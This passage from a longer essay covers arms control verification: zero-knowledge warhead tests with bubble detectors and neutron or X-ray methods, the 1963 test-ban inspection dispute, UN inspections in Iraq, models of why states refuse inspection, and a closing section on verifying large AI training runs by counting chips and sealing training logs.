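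The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied this idea to warheads in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014). Their method replaces the buckets with bubble detectors, which contain droplets of liquid that can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. The detectors have no electronics to tamper with, and people can count the bubbles afterwards.

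A machine sends a beam of neutrons through the sealed container towards an array of these detectors. Thicker and denser parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so fresh detectors would record an image of the inside. The host prevents this by secretly exposing each detector to neutrons beforehand. This preload leaves many bubbles where the warhead will let few neutrons through, and few where it will let many through. With a real warhead in place, the beam then brings every detector to about the same total number of bubbles.

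Glaser (2015) gives that total as 5,000 bubbles in the simulations for the Nature paper. A fresh detector would record this number with nothing in the beam, so both sides can know it in advance. Suppose that at one position a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 2,000 bubbles. The host preloads that detector with about 3,000, and the final count is about 5,000. At another position the warhead might add 3,500 and the host would preload 1,500, again making about 5,000. Because the final count is about the same at every position, a real warhead produces the same flat picture as an empty beam.

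Suppose the host has replaced part of the warhead with a lighter material, so the object adds 2,600 bubbles at the first position. The detector will end up with about 5,600. The inspector can see that something is wrong, but she still doesn't know how many bubbles a real warhead would have added.

### Why the preload needs its own noise

The final count is rarely exactly 5,000, because neutrons arrive at random. They arrive independently and at a steady average rate, so the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is the square root of the average. For 5,000 bubbles this is about 71, so if no one has cheated, most readings fall between 4,860 and 5,140. A reading of 5,600 is more than eight standard deviations above the average, which is far too high to be explained by chance.

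The random variation could reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 3,000 bubbles in the detector each time, only the 2,000 from the warhead would vary, so the standard deviation of the total would be about 45, not 71. An inspector who repeated the measurement could square the standard deviation she observed to get roughly 2,000. With 200 readings, her estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true figure. Repeating this at other positions would give her a rough image of the warhead.

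The host therefore prepares the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies at random around 3,000. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of their variances. The preload contributes a variance of 3,000 and the warhead 2,000, for a total of 5,000. At the position where the preload is 1,500 and the warhead adds 3,500, the total is again 5,000. The inspector learns nothing from the average or the spread that she could not have predicted before the test.

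This works only if preloaded bubbles don't age or look different from new ones. The host has to keep the temperature steady, because it affects how the detectors respond, and cover the detectors, for instance with black tape, so that the inspector can't count the bubbles before the test.

### How random choice catches a dishonest host

A host who knows that a false item will add 2,600 bubbles could preload its detector with 2,400, so the total is still 5,000. To prevent this, the host has to offer detectors in pairs, and the inspector chooses which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the item under test. The table shows the expected totals if a real warhead adds 2,000 bubbles and the false item adds 2,600.

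| Preloads in the pair | Total for the reference warhead | Total for the false item |
|---|---|---|
| Both 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| Both 2,400 | 4,400 | 5,000 |
| Both 2,700 | 4,700 | 5,300 |
| 3,000 and 2,400, assigned as the host hoped | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 3,000 and 2,400, assigned the other way round | 4,400 | 5,600 |

A cheating host can do no better than prepare one detector for the real warhead and one for the fake, and hope that each is used with the matching item. That works half the time in a single round. The host's chance of escaping detection falls to about 3% after five independent rounds and about 0.1% after ten. The method protects the host's secrets only if the host follows the rules, because a count of 4,400 from the reference warhead, unlike the count both sides expected, could reveal something about its design.

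Inspectors could test a larger batch at once. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) considers a host who presents nine fakes beside one reference warhead and prepares nine false preloads to match the fakes. The inspector has a one in ten chance of giving the only honest preload to the reference warhead. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the host has a 19% chance of escaping detection in one round. Further rounds would reduce this chance too.

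Genuine warheads will sometimes fail inspection by chance. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a simulation in which the alarm was set so that 5% of genuine items failed. The genuine item was a model of a British test object made of rings of tungsten and other materials, and the fake had lead in place of the tungsten. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the fake less than 1% of the time. If the same alarm were used for 1,000 genuine warheads, about 50 would fail at first, but only two or three of those would fail a second independent test. The two governments would need to agree on retesting beforehand, because otherwise each false alarm could lead to an accusation of cheating.

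Two genuine warheads may also differ slightly because of how they were made. The inspector might notice such a difference, so the host could shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector would then know that the objects differed but not where.

### Tests with stand-ins

Philippe and colleagues built a small version with bubble detectors and arrangements of metal cubes under a hood. It worked for a matching object, and its weakest result came when they replaced a single steel cube with aluminium. A genuine object would differ that much by chance about 1.3% of the time, so they suggested a stricter test or more repetition. Chance variation is about 3% for the roughly 1,200 bubbles they used in total, and it would fall to about 1.4% with 5,000, making small changes easier to notice.

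Their method detects changes in shape and density better than changes in isotope, because high-energy neutrons interact in much the same way with most of the heavy metals involved. A host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with less pure plutonium, which is easier to get from power reactors. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looked for methods that would detect this substitution.

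One of these uses a beam of X-rays. The nuclei of each isotope absorb X-rays at a few precise energies, so a beam that has passed through a warhead is weaker at those energies. The beam then hits a foil that contains secret amounts of the same isotopes, and detectors measure the X-rays the foil emits. Because the inspector doesn't know what is in the foil, she can't easily calculate what is in the warhead. But she can compare the tested warhead with the reference warhead by using the same foil for both.

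In 2016, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues simulated the method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, using a model of the Soviet warhead from the Black Sea experiment. Danagoulian, one of the project's leaders, told MIT News, "You can't hack the laws of nature." That may be true of the foil, but inspectors would still use electronic detectors and need to make sure nobody switched the foil between measurements. Vavrek and colleagues, who later tested the method with real objects, acknowledged that it was not fully zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the detailed readings from the foil. They suggested adding secret amounts of warhead material to the beam's path, so that the inspector could calculate only an upper limit on the amount in the warhead.

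Danagoulian then worked on another method with slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated a version in which the host places a mask beside the pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at the centre of the weapon. The mask is thick where the pit is thin and vice versa, so together they look like a flat plate. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) replaced the mask with a simpler filter and tested the method physically.

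The table compares the main results. Only three of the five tests used real objects, and none of those objects was a nuclear weapon.

| Method and year | Genuine object | Fakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble detectors, physical test, 2016 | Steel and aluminium cubes | Cubes swapped, added, removed or replaced | Three fakes clearly caught, one less clearly |
| X-rays and foil, simulation, 2016 | Model of a Soviet warhead | A standard set of fakes | Over 99.9% chance of detection with two 21-second measurements |
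| X-rays and foil, physical test, 2017 | Depleted uranium between plastic plates | Lead in place of all or half the uranium | Fakes 4.6 to 10.7 standard deviations off, with about an hour per object |
| Slow neutrons and mask, simulation, 2018 | Hollow sphere of weapons-grade plutonium | The same shape in reactor-grade plutonium | Clear difference with about 100,000 neutrons |
| Slow neutrons and filter, physical test, 2019 | Cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten | Wrong proportions of the metals, or a box of the same thickness | All fakes rejected, with about five minutes per measurement |

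The box in the 2019 test matched the cylinder perfectly from the front, and the team told them apart only by turning both to other angles. An inspector should therefore choose the angles at random, and the host has to provide a new filter for each angle so that the inspector can't combine the results into a picture.

Real warheads would be harder to measure than these stand-ins because they are thicker and the useful signals from weapons material are weaker. Vavrek and colleagues would have needed measurements hundreds or thousands of times longer for some designs with their own equipment. They estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could reduce this to 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one uranium design, but that the most difficult plutonium design would still take about five hours. These estimates came from published warhead models, since university researchers can't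 test secret designs.

A warhead's explosives would block nearly all of the slow neutrons, so the host would first have to remove the pit in a closed room. Inspectors could check that nobody brought anything in or out, and use a Geiger counter to confirm that no plutonium was hidden among the other parts. But they would need to trust their control of the room as well as the measurement.

Researchers have also returned to computer-based methods. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) proposes using a neural network to analyse encrypted measurements. This might keep the data secret from the inspector, but somebody would still have to check the detectors and software. According to the paper, nobody has fully worked out the best procedure despite decades of research.

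Mayhew and colleagues gathered 25 diplomats, military experts and officials for three days to practise negotiating the verification of warheads. In 2024 the UN General Assembly began setting up a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, and it expects the group to start work in 2027. Governments with nuclear weapons would still have to let their own laboratories try the most promising methods on real warheads, and then agree to use them on each other's.

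### Finding a genuine reference warhead

Every template method depends on the reference warhead being genuine. If it were fake, every matching fake would pass the test and real warheads would fail.

Under the usual proposal, inspectors arrive at a missile base without warning and choose a warhead from a missile that is ready for use. A state relies on those missiles to deter an attack, so putting dummies on them would be risky. Both sides would then stay with the warhead until it reached the test site. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) suggests that inspectors could also take warheads from several missiles and compare them with the rest. If they all match and at least one is real, they must all be real.

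If a host had put dummies on 10% of its missiles, a single random choice would pick a dummy 10% of the time. The chance that five random choices were all dummies would be about one in 100,000, and if the five included both real warheads and dummies, they would not match one another.

But a reference warhead is useful only for checking others of the same type. A state may have retired the missiles that carried an older type, or may keep some warheads separate from their missiles in peacetime. Inspectors might then have no missile to choose from, and they would have less reason to believe that a warhead from a storeroom is real. The host could also try to swap the reference warhead on its way to the test site. Vavrek and colleagues leave the question open because a full answer would require secret knowledge of how a country moves and stores its weapons. Governments may know more about this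 than university researchers do, but the solution would still involve letting foreigners remove a warhead from a working missile.

### Warheads that nobody declares

Even a perfect test covers only the objects that the host presents. If a state had 1,020 warheads and declared 1,000, all 1,000 could pass while the other 20 stayed hidden. Inspectors could not search the country with detectors, because those work over tens of metres at best and shielding can defeat them.

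The IAEA had a related problem with its inspections of civilian nuclear sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors at first concentrated on the places that governments declared and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In each case, the programme either came to light or ended before it had produced a weapon. In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved stronger rules, which gave inspectors access to more places and information in states that accepted them. But a finished warhead would be harder to find than a weapons programme, because it is small and can exist without a factory.

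Checking for hidden weapons can require broad access. After South Africa gave up its small nuclear arsenal, it let IAEA inspectors go anywhere at any time and reconstruct the history of the country's programme, which they did to look for anything missing from its account. A state that gives up all its nuclear weapons can accept such a search more easily than one that plans to keep some, because it no longer has an arsenal to protect.

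## Why states refuse inspections that would reassure them

A state that turns inspectors away may be cheating, or it may only fear that they would see other secrets. Diplomats struggled to tell which was true in talks over nuclear tests in the early 1960s, as did UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s.

### Three inspections a year or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed, but the talks went on. The hardest question was how to detect underground tests.

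A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris across borders, but an underground test may leave only a tremor to detect from abroad. An explosion pushes the ground outward, whereas an earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Seismologists could often see this difference in a strong signal but not in a weak one. In February 1963 William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified, suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. He thought other information might explain as many as half of them. Inspectors would have to visit some of the rest to look for signs such as drilling or radioactivity.

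Moscow offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when Washington wanted 20, according to a chronology in Time magazine. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", and revived it in December 1962. By February 1963 Washington had come down to seven.

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official account of the talks, describes two informal conversations between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev therefore thought he was accepting an American offer, but President Kennedy told him there had been no such offer.

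Suppose 25 tremors a year remained unexplained, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Seven inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching the test, and three would have a 12% chance. If four of the 25 were tests, the chances of reaching at least one would rise to 76% and 42%. Seven inspections would have been a much better deterrent than three, but neither would have made detection close to certain.

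Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The Soviet diplomat Fedorenko made a similar point about the American figure in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, arguing that the United States could not have halved its demand if the original number had had any basis. This was only partly fair, because American seismology had improved in the meantime. But Kennedy also had to satisfy the Senate, which would vote on any treaty. Kennedy (1963) told Khrushchev that inspections were essential, and not just because of the concern in Congress.

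Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. His fear had some basis, since Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory in May 1960. He preferred automatic seismic stations, sealed "black boxes" that would record tremors inside the Soviet Union. Kennedy's science adviser replied that the stations could not replace inspections, because scientists knew too little about Soviet earthquakes.

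### Muffled explosions

American opponents of a full ban also argued that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The gas would have room to expand before it pressed on the rock, so the tremor would be much weaker. Specialists call this cavity decoupling. A muffled test might not appear on the list of suspicious tremors, in which case no number of inspections would catch it.

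The effect was real, but the state would have to find or dig a suitable cavity, keep the radioactivity inside, and hide the work. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheating state could do all this, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what the state would risk if caught. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that Washington had tacitly admitted that few inspections were needed by asking for only seven, but a government may accept few inspections because it can't get more.

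Daley draws on a history of these disputes by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher. Scientists can estimate how small an explosion their instruments will detect and how often the instruments will raise a false alarm, but not how much remaining risk is acceptable, so politicians decide whether verification is "adequate". An opponent of a treaty can therefore always point to one more way of cheating and demand a stricter check. Some of these objections expose real defects, and others are attempts to kill the treaty.

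Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections a year "should not be impossible to resolve", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. In April 1963 newspapers reported a rumoured compromise of 30 inspections over several years, or slightly more than four a year. American officials said nobody had discussed a specific number, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

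On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors, and signed it in Moscow on 5 August. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, suspected that Khrushchev wanted a treaty quickly to isolate China, which would refuse to join.

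According to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, Western governments had long feared that a treaty with weak controls would set a bad precedent. They avoided this by leaving underground tests, which they couldn't check, out of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty reduced fallout, but the arms race continued through underground testing. American agencies began preparing larger underground tests the same month the United States signed the treaty.

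### UN inspectors and American spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and set up a commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years. The inspectors learned how much they had missed only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

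Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman (2019), drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, state in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams. They add that it "reportedly" used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for concealing the banned programmes also ran his personal security. Anyone who learned enough about the palaces or that office to rule out hidden weapons would also learn how to reach him. In recordings the Americans later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The inspectors left in December 1998,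 shortly before American and British air strikes, and UN inspections did not resume until late 2002.

American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Before the war, senior American officials had taken his obstruction of inspections as a sign of guilt. Their intelligence agencies had been fooled before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them.

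Koblentz found no evidence for the common belief that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, and a good deal against it. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, he would have accepted them and the war would not have happened. He might well have accepted them, but avoiding the war would also have required Washington to leave a disarmed Saddam in power, and inspectors to stay for as long as he might restart his programmes.

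### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why two states in an arms race so rarely make a deal that would preserve the same balance of power for less money, even though both would be better off. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could end that fear by letting its rival inspect it.

They model the problem as a game between two states. One can arm in secret. The other can attack or build up its own forces, or it can offer concessions in return for restraint. The first state keeps the deal only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. If we ignore the lower value people put on future benefits, the condition is:

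(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the new weapon within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for restraint, and the cheating state loses it once exposed. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished before getting it, and k is the cost of trying.

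Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 0.5. The right-hand side is 5.5 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so τ, the chance of detection, must be at least 50%. If the rival's satellites and spies already provide that, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If they provide only 20%, a deal requires the host to let inspectors in.

Inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. The more they see, the more tempted their government will be to use it, and the government can't convincingly promise that it won't. Above a certain level of access, the deal is no longer safe for the host. Suppose the inspecting state needs at least a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If the host can safely allow enough access for a 60% chance, anything between 50% and 60% will satisfy both sides. If it can safely allow only enough for a 40% chance, no level of access will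 satisfy both, and arming continues even though both states would prefer to stop.

The model implies that the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying. Perfect monitoring would leave the inspecting side no worse prepared than without a deal. This is less reassuring for single-point risks, because a government that learns at once of a theft or a leak may still be unable to reverse it. The model also covers only deliberate arming by governments, not theft.

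### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq, the Cold War and the period between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships in treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one.

Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on both, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany. France insisted on inspections for any wider agreement, but Britain refused, partly because its own stocks were so low. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspectors would have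 revealed how little that promise was worth. The United States worried that Japan would learn about its defences in the Philippines from inspections.

The Cold War provides a closer comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union first failed and then succeeded in reaching an agreement on the same class of weapon. From 1980 to 1983 they discussed land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive factories.

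When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans narrowed the plan to one missile factory. They designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones, much as an information barrier does for warheads. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the risk acceptable.

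These cases fit the theory well, and the documents show officials explicitly weighing the trade-off. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and other things changed between the two rounds of talks, including the Soviet leader. The trade-off probably blocked some agreements that both sides wanted, though it is harder to show that it was the main obstacle in most arms races.

### Weapons that resemble ordinary goods

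The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this with two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors would come across. They examined 24 technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed over time.

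| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with little or no inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with close inspection: nuclear material | Almost no agreements: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Nuclear material shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But inspecting the plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not mention a wider military danger. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack.

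Satellites became harder to limit by treaty as they improved. By the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American satellites.

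The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the worst group, and it has no inspectors. The theory therefore fits what happened. But Vaynman and Volpe did the technology ratings themselves, and only two of their 29 cases fall in the most promising group. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for one of those two, the missile limits of 1972, while Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that military missiles had come to look different from space rockets.

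### When rivals try anyway

Governments sometimes agree suddenly to inspections they had refused for years, even though technology changes slowly. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman attributes this partly to political upheaval. She counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when a change of leader or domestic unrest makes a state harder to predict.

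Political upheaval can lead states to accept monitoring in two ways. States that used to trust each other informally may hedge by writing down their understanding and adding light monitoring. States that expected each other to cheat may risk a deal because it now has some chance of working, but they will want close inspection. The INF Treaty is an example of the second. American officials could not agree on whether the new Soviet leaders were sincere, while Soviet advisers studied the scandals and election losses that had weakened President Reagan. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, also first admitted foreign visitors during an upheaval, although those visits did not lead to lasting inspections.

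If governments designed verification around danger alone, the deadliest weapons would have the strictest checks. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this on 31 agreements from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of checking mechanisms
- how deep inspectors may go
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
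- whether inspections happen automatically
- whether the treaty provides for national technical means
- how much of a weapon's life the checks cover

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.7 and New START scored 56.8, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, about half the score of a treaty on observation flights. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does, and that two evenly matched rivals can demand more of each other than a large group of states can.

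The researchers scored the treaties at a two-day research event and chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. They did not test their political explanation. The Biological Weapons Convention would score low under most reasonable weightings because it has hardly any checks, but a two-point difference between START I and New START means little.

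### Agreements that bind the honest

Some critics think that better inspections would not solve the main problem. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states because they will not give up weapons they think they need, and that once they are friendly they hardly need a treaty. Dodge (2026) extends this argument to the present in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank.

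Dodge argues that the United States keeps its agreements strictly, and even forgoes things they permit, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. The United States still observes a 1996 ban on all nuclear tests, though the Senate refused to ratify it. The Soviet Union greatly increased its number of warheads after the 1972 agreements. In a foreword, Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute, adds that American officials are slow to confront violations because they want to protect the negotiations.

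The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for this view, because nobody punished Moscow for it. The increase in warheads is weaker evidence, because the 1972 agreements limited missile launchers and not the number of warheads on each missile. Most of the increase was legal, so it is better evidence that negotiators left a gap than that Moscow cheated.

Coe and Vaynman's work offers the partial reply that a deal with good enough monitoring does not depend on goodwill, because the other side can see cheating and respond before the cheater benefits. Payne also goes too far in expecting that hostile states will not limit weapons they value. The naval treaties held back spending on large warships for over a decade, and the INF Treaty led two hostile states to destroy a whole class of missile.

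But the reply assumes that governments will act on what they detect. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019, and in those five years neither diplomacy nor sanctions ended the violation. Dodge is right that inspections can't give governments the will to respond. Her evidence supports agreeing on penalties in advance better than it supports having no agreements, although a state that expects to cheat is unlikely to accept severe penalties.

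### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but its inspections had stopped in 2020, when the two sides suspended them because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data, which deprived Russia of information but did not get inspections restarted.

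The American, Chinese and Russian presidents held their first three-way meeting on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated a 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, and *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports no immediate breakthrough.

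Washington wants China to join any new nuclear limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, and Beijing has long said that they must make deep cuts first. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Beijing still insists on this, but the Arms Control Association noted that the statement Xi Jinping released before the meeting did not repeat the demand. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, but Trump said the same day that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up. He said deep cuts would be hard for him to make.

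Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a channel for communicating in a crisis. American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing.

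## Checking AI training without seeing the model

The United States and China have no treaty limiting advanced AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail how the two countries might verify compliance with one. In a deliberately demanding example from Daley, each country would declare in advance every training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computing, and would let the other monitor it. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was about to build, but would not limit the size of either country's runs.

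Developers train a model by passing large amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so training compute roughly indicates what a new model may be able to do.

Under Daley's plan, national laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments might prefer to do this themselves. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral arms control agreements.

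### Why a large run is hard to hide

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer wants to finish a run of that size in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips must together perform about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14, roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 achieves in practice, the developer needs about 32,000 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the full set would cost about $1 billion.

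If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the cluster needs about 45 megawatts. That is about as much as 37,000 average American homes use, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the site must remove. The table shows the same calculation for smaller runs.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
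| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10^22 | 3 or 4 | about 4.5 kilowatts |

A run at the top of the table needs an industrial site with its own large power supply, while one at the bottom would fit in an office. A developer trying to cheat could also use fewer chips by training for longer. The largest run would need only about 8,000 chips if it were spread over a year.

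Satellites may reveal that a large computing site exists, but not what it is being used for. The same cluster can train a new model, serve paying customers or analyse intelligence. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how far the host has enriched its uranium. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no such physical trace.

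### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored sites keep the agreement, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The simplest way to check monitored sites is to send people to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors do this at data centres and set up cameras to make sure that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

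Governments could start such inspections almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary* of that work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes the method as ready, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow down the area. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. If a state extracted the key, it could have another device answer in the chip's place. Manufacturers did not design today's chips to withstand a determined government.

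Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the factory. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. If a country holds 3.2 million of them and inspectors account for 99%, the missing 32,000 would be enough for an undeclared training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Scher and colleagues would look for missing chips by combining sales records, power monitoring, national intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Whistleblowers may matter most, because a large secret project needs many people. If 500 people knew about such a project and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 92%, compared with 22% if only 50 hand-picked people knew. *Article X* of a draft treaty published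 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and cancel any contract that stopped them from speaking, though a government that broke the rest of the treaty might ignore this article too.

Much of the recent engineering work does not address hidden sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, but excludes undeclared computers from its scope. When a reader raised the same gap in the draft design *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, its author agreed that the problem was very important but thought the solutions were more political than technical. A hidden cluster of 32,000 chips should be easier to find than a hidden warhead, but a cluster of 320 might not be.

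### Sealing the log

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of what the chips did, which the developer has to record during training. The developer could save a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the training code and a list of the data used since the last copy. Anyone with these records could rebuild the model, so no developer would give them to a rival.

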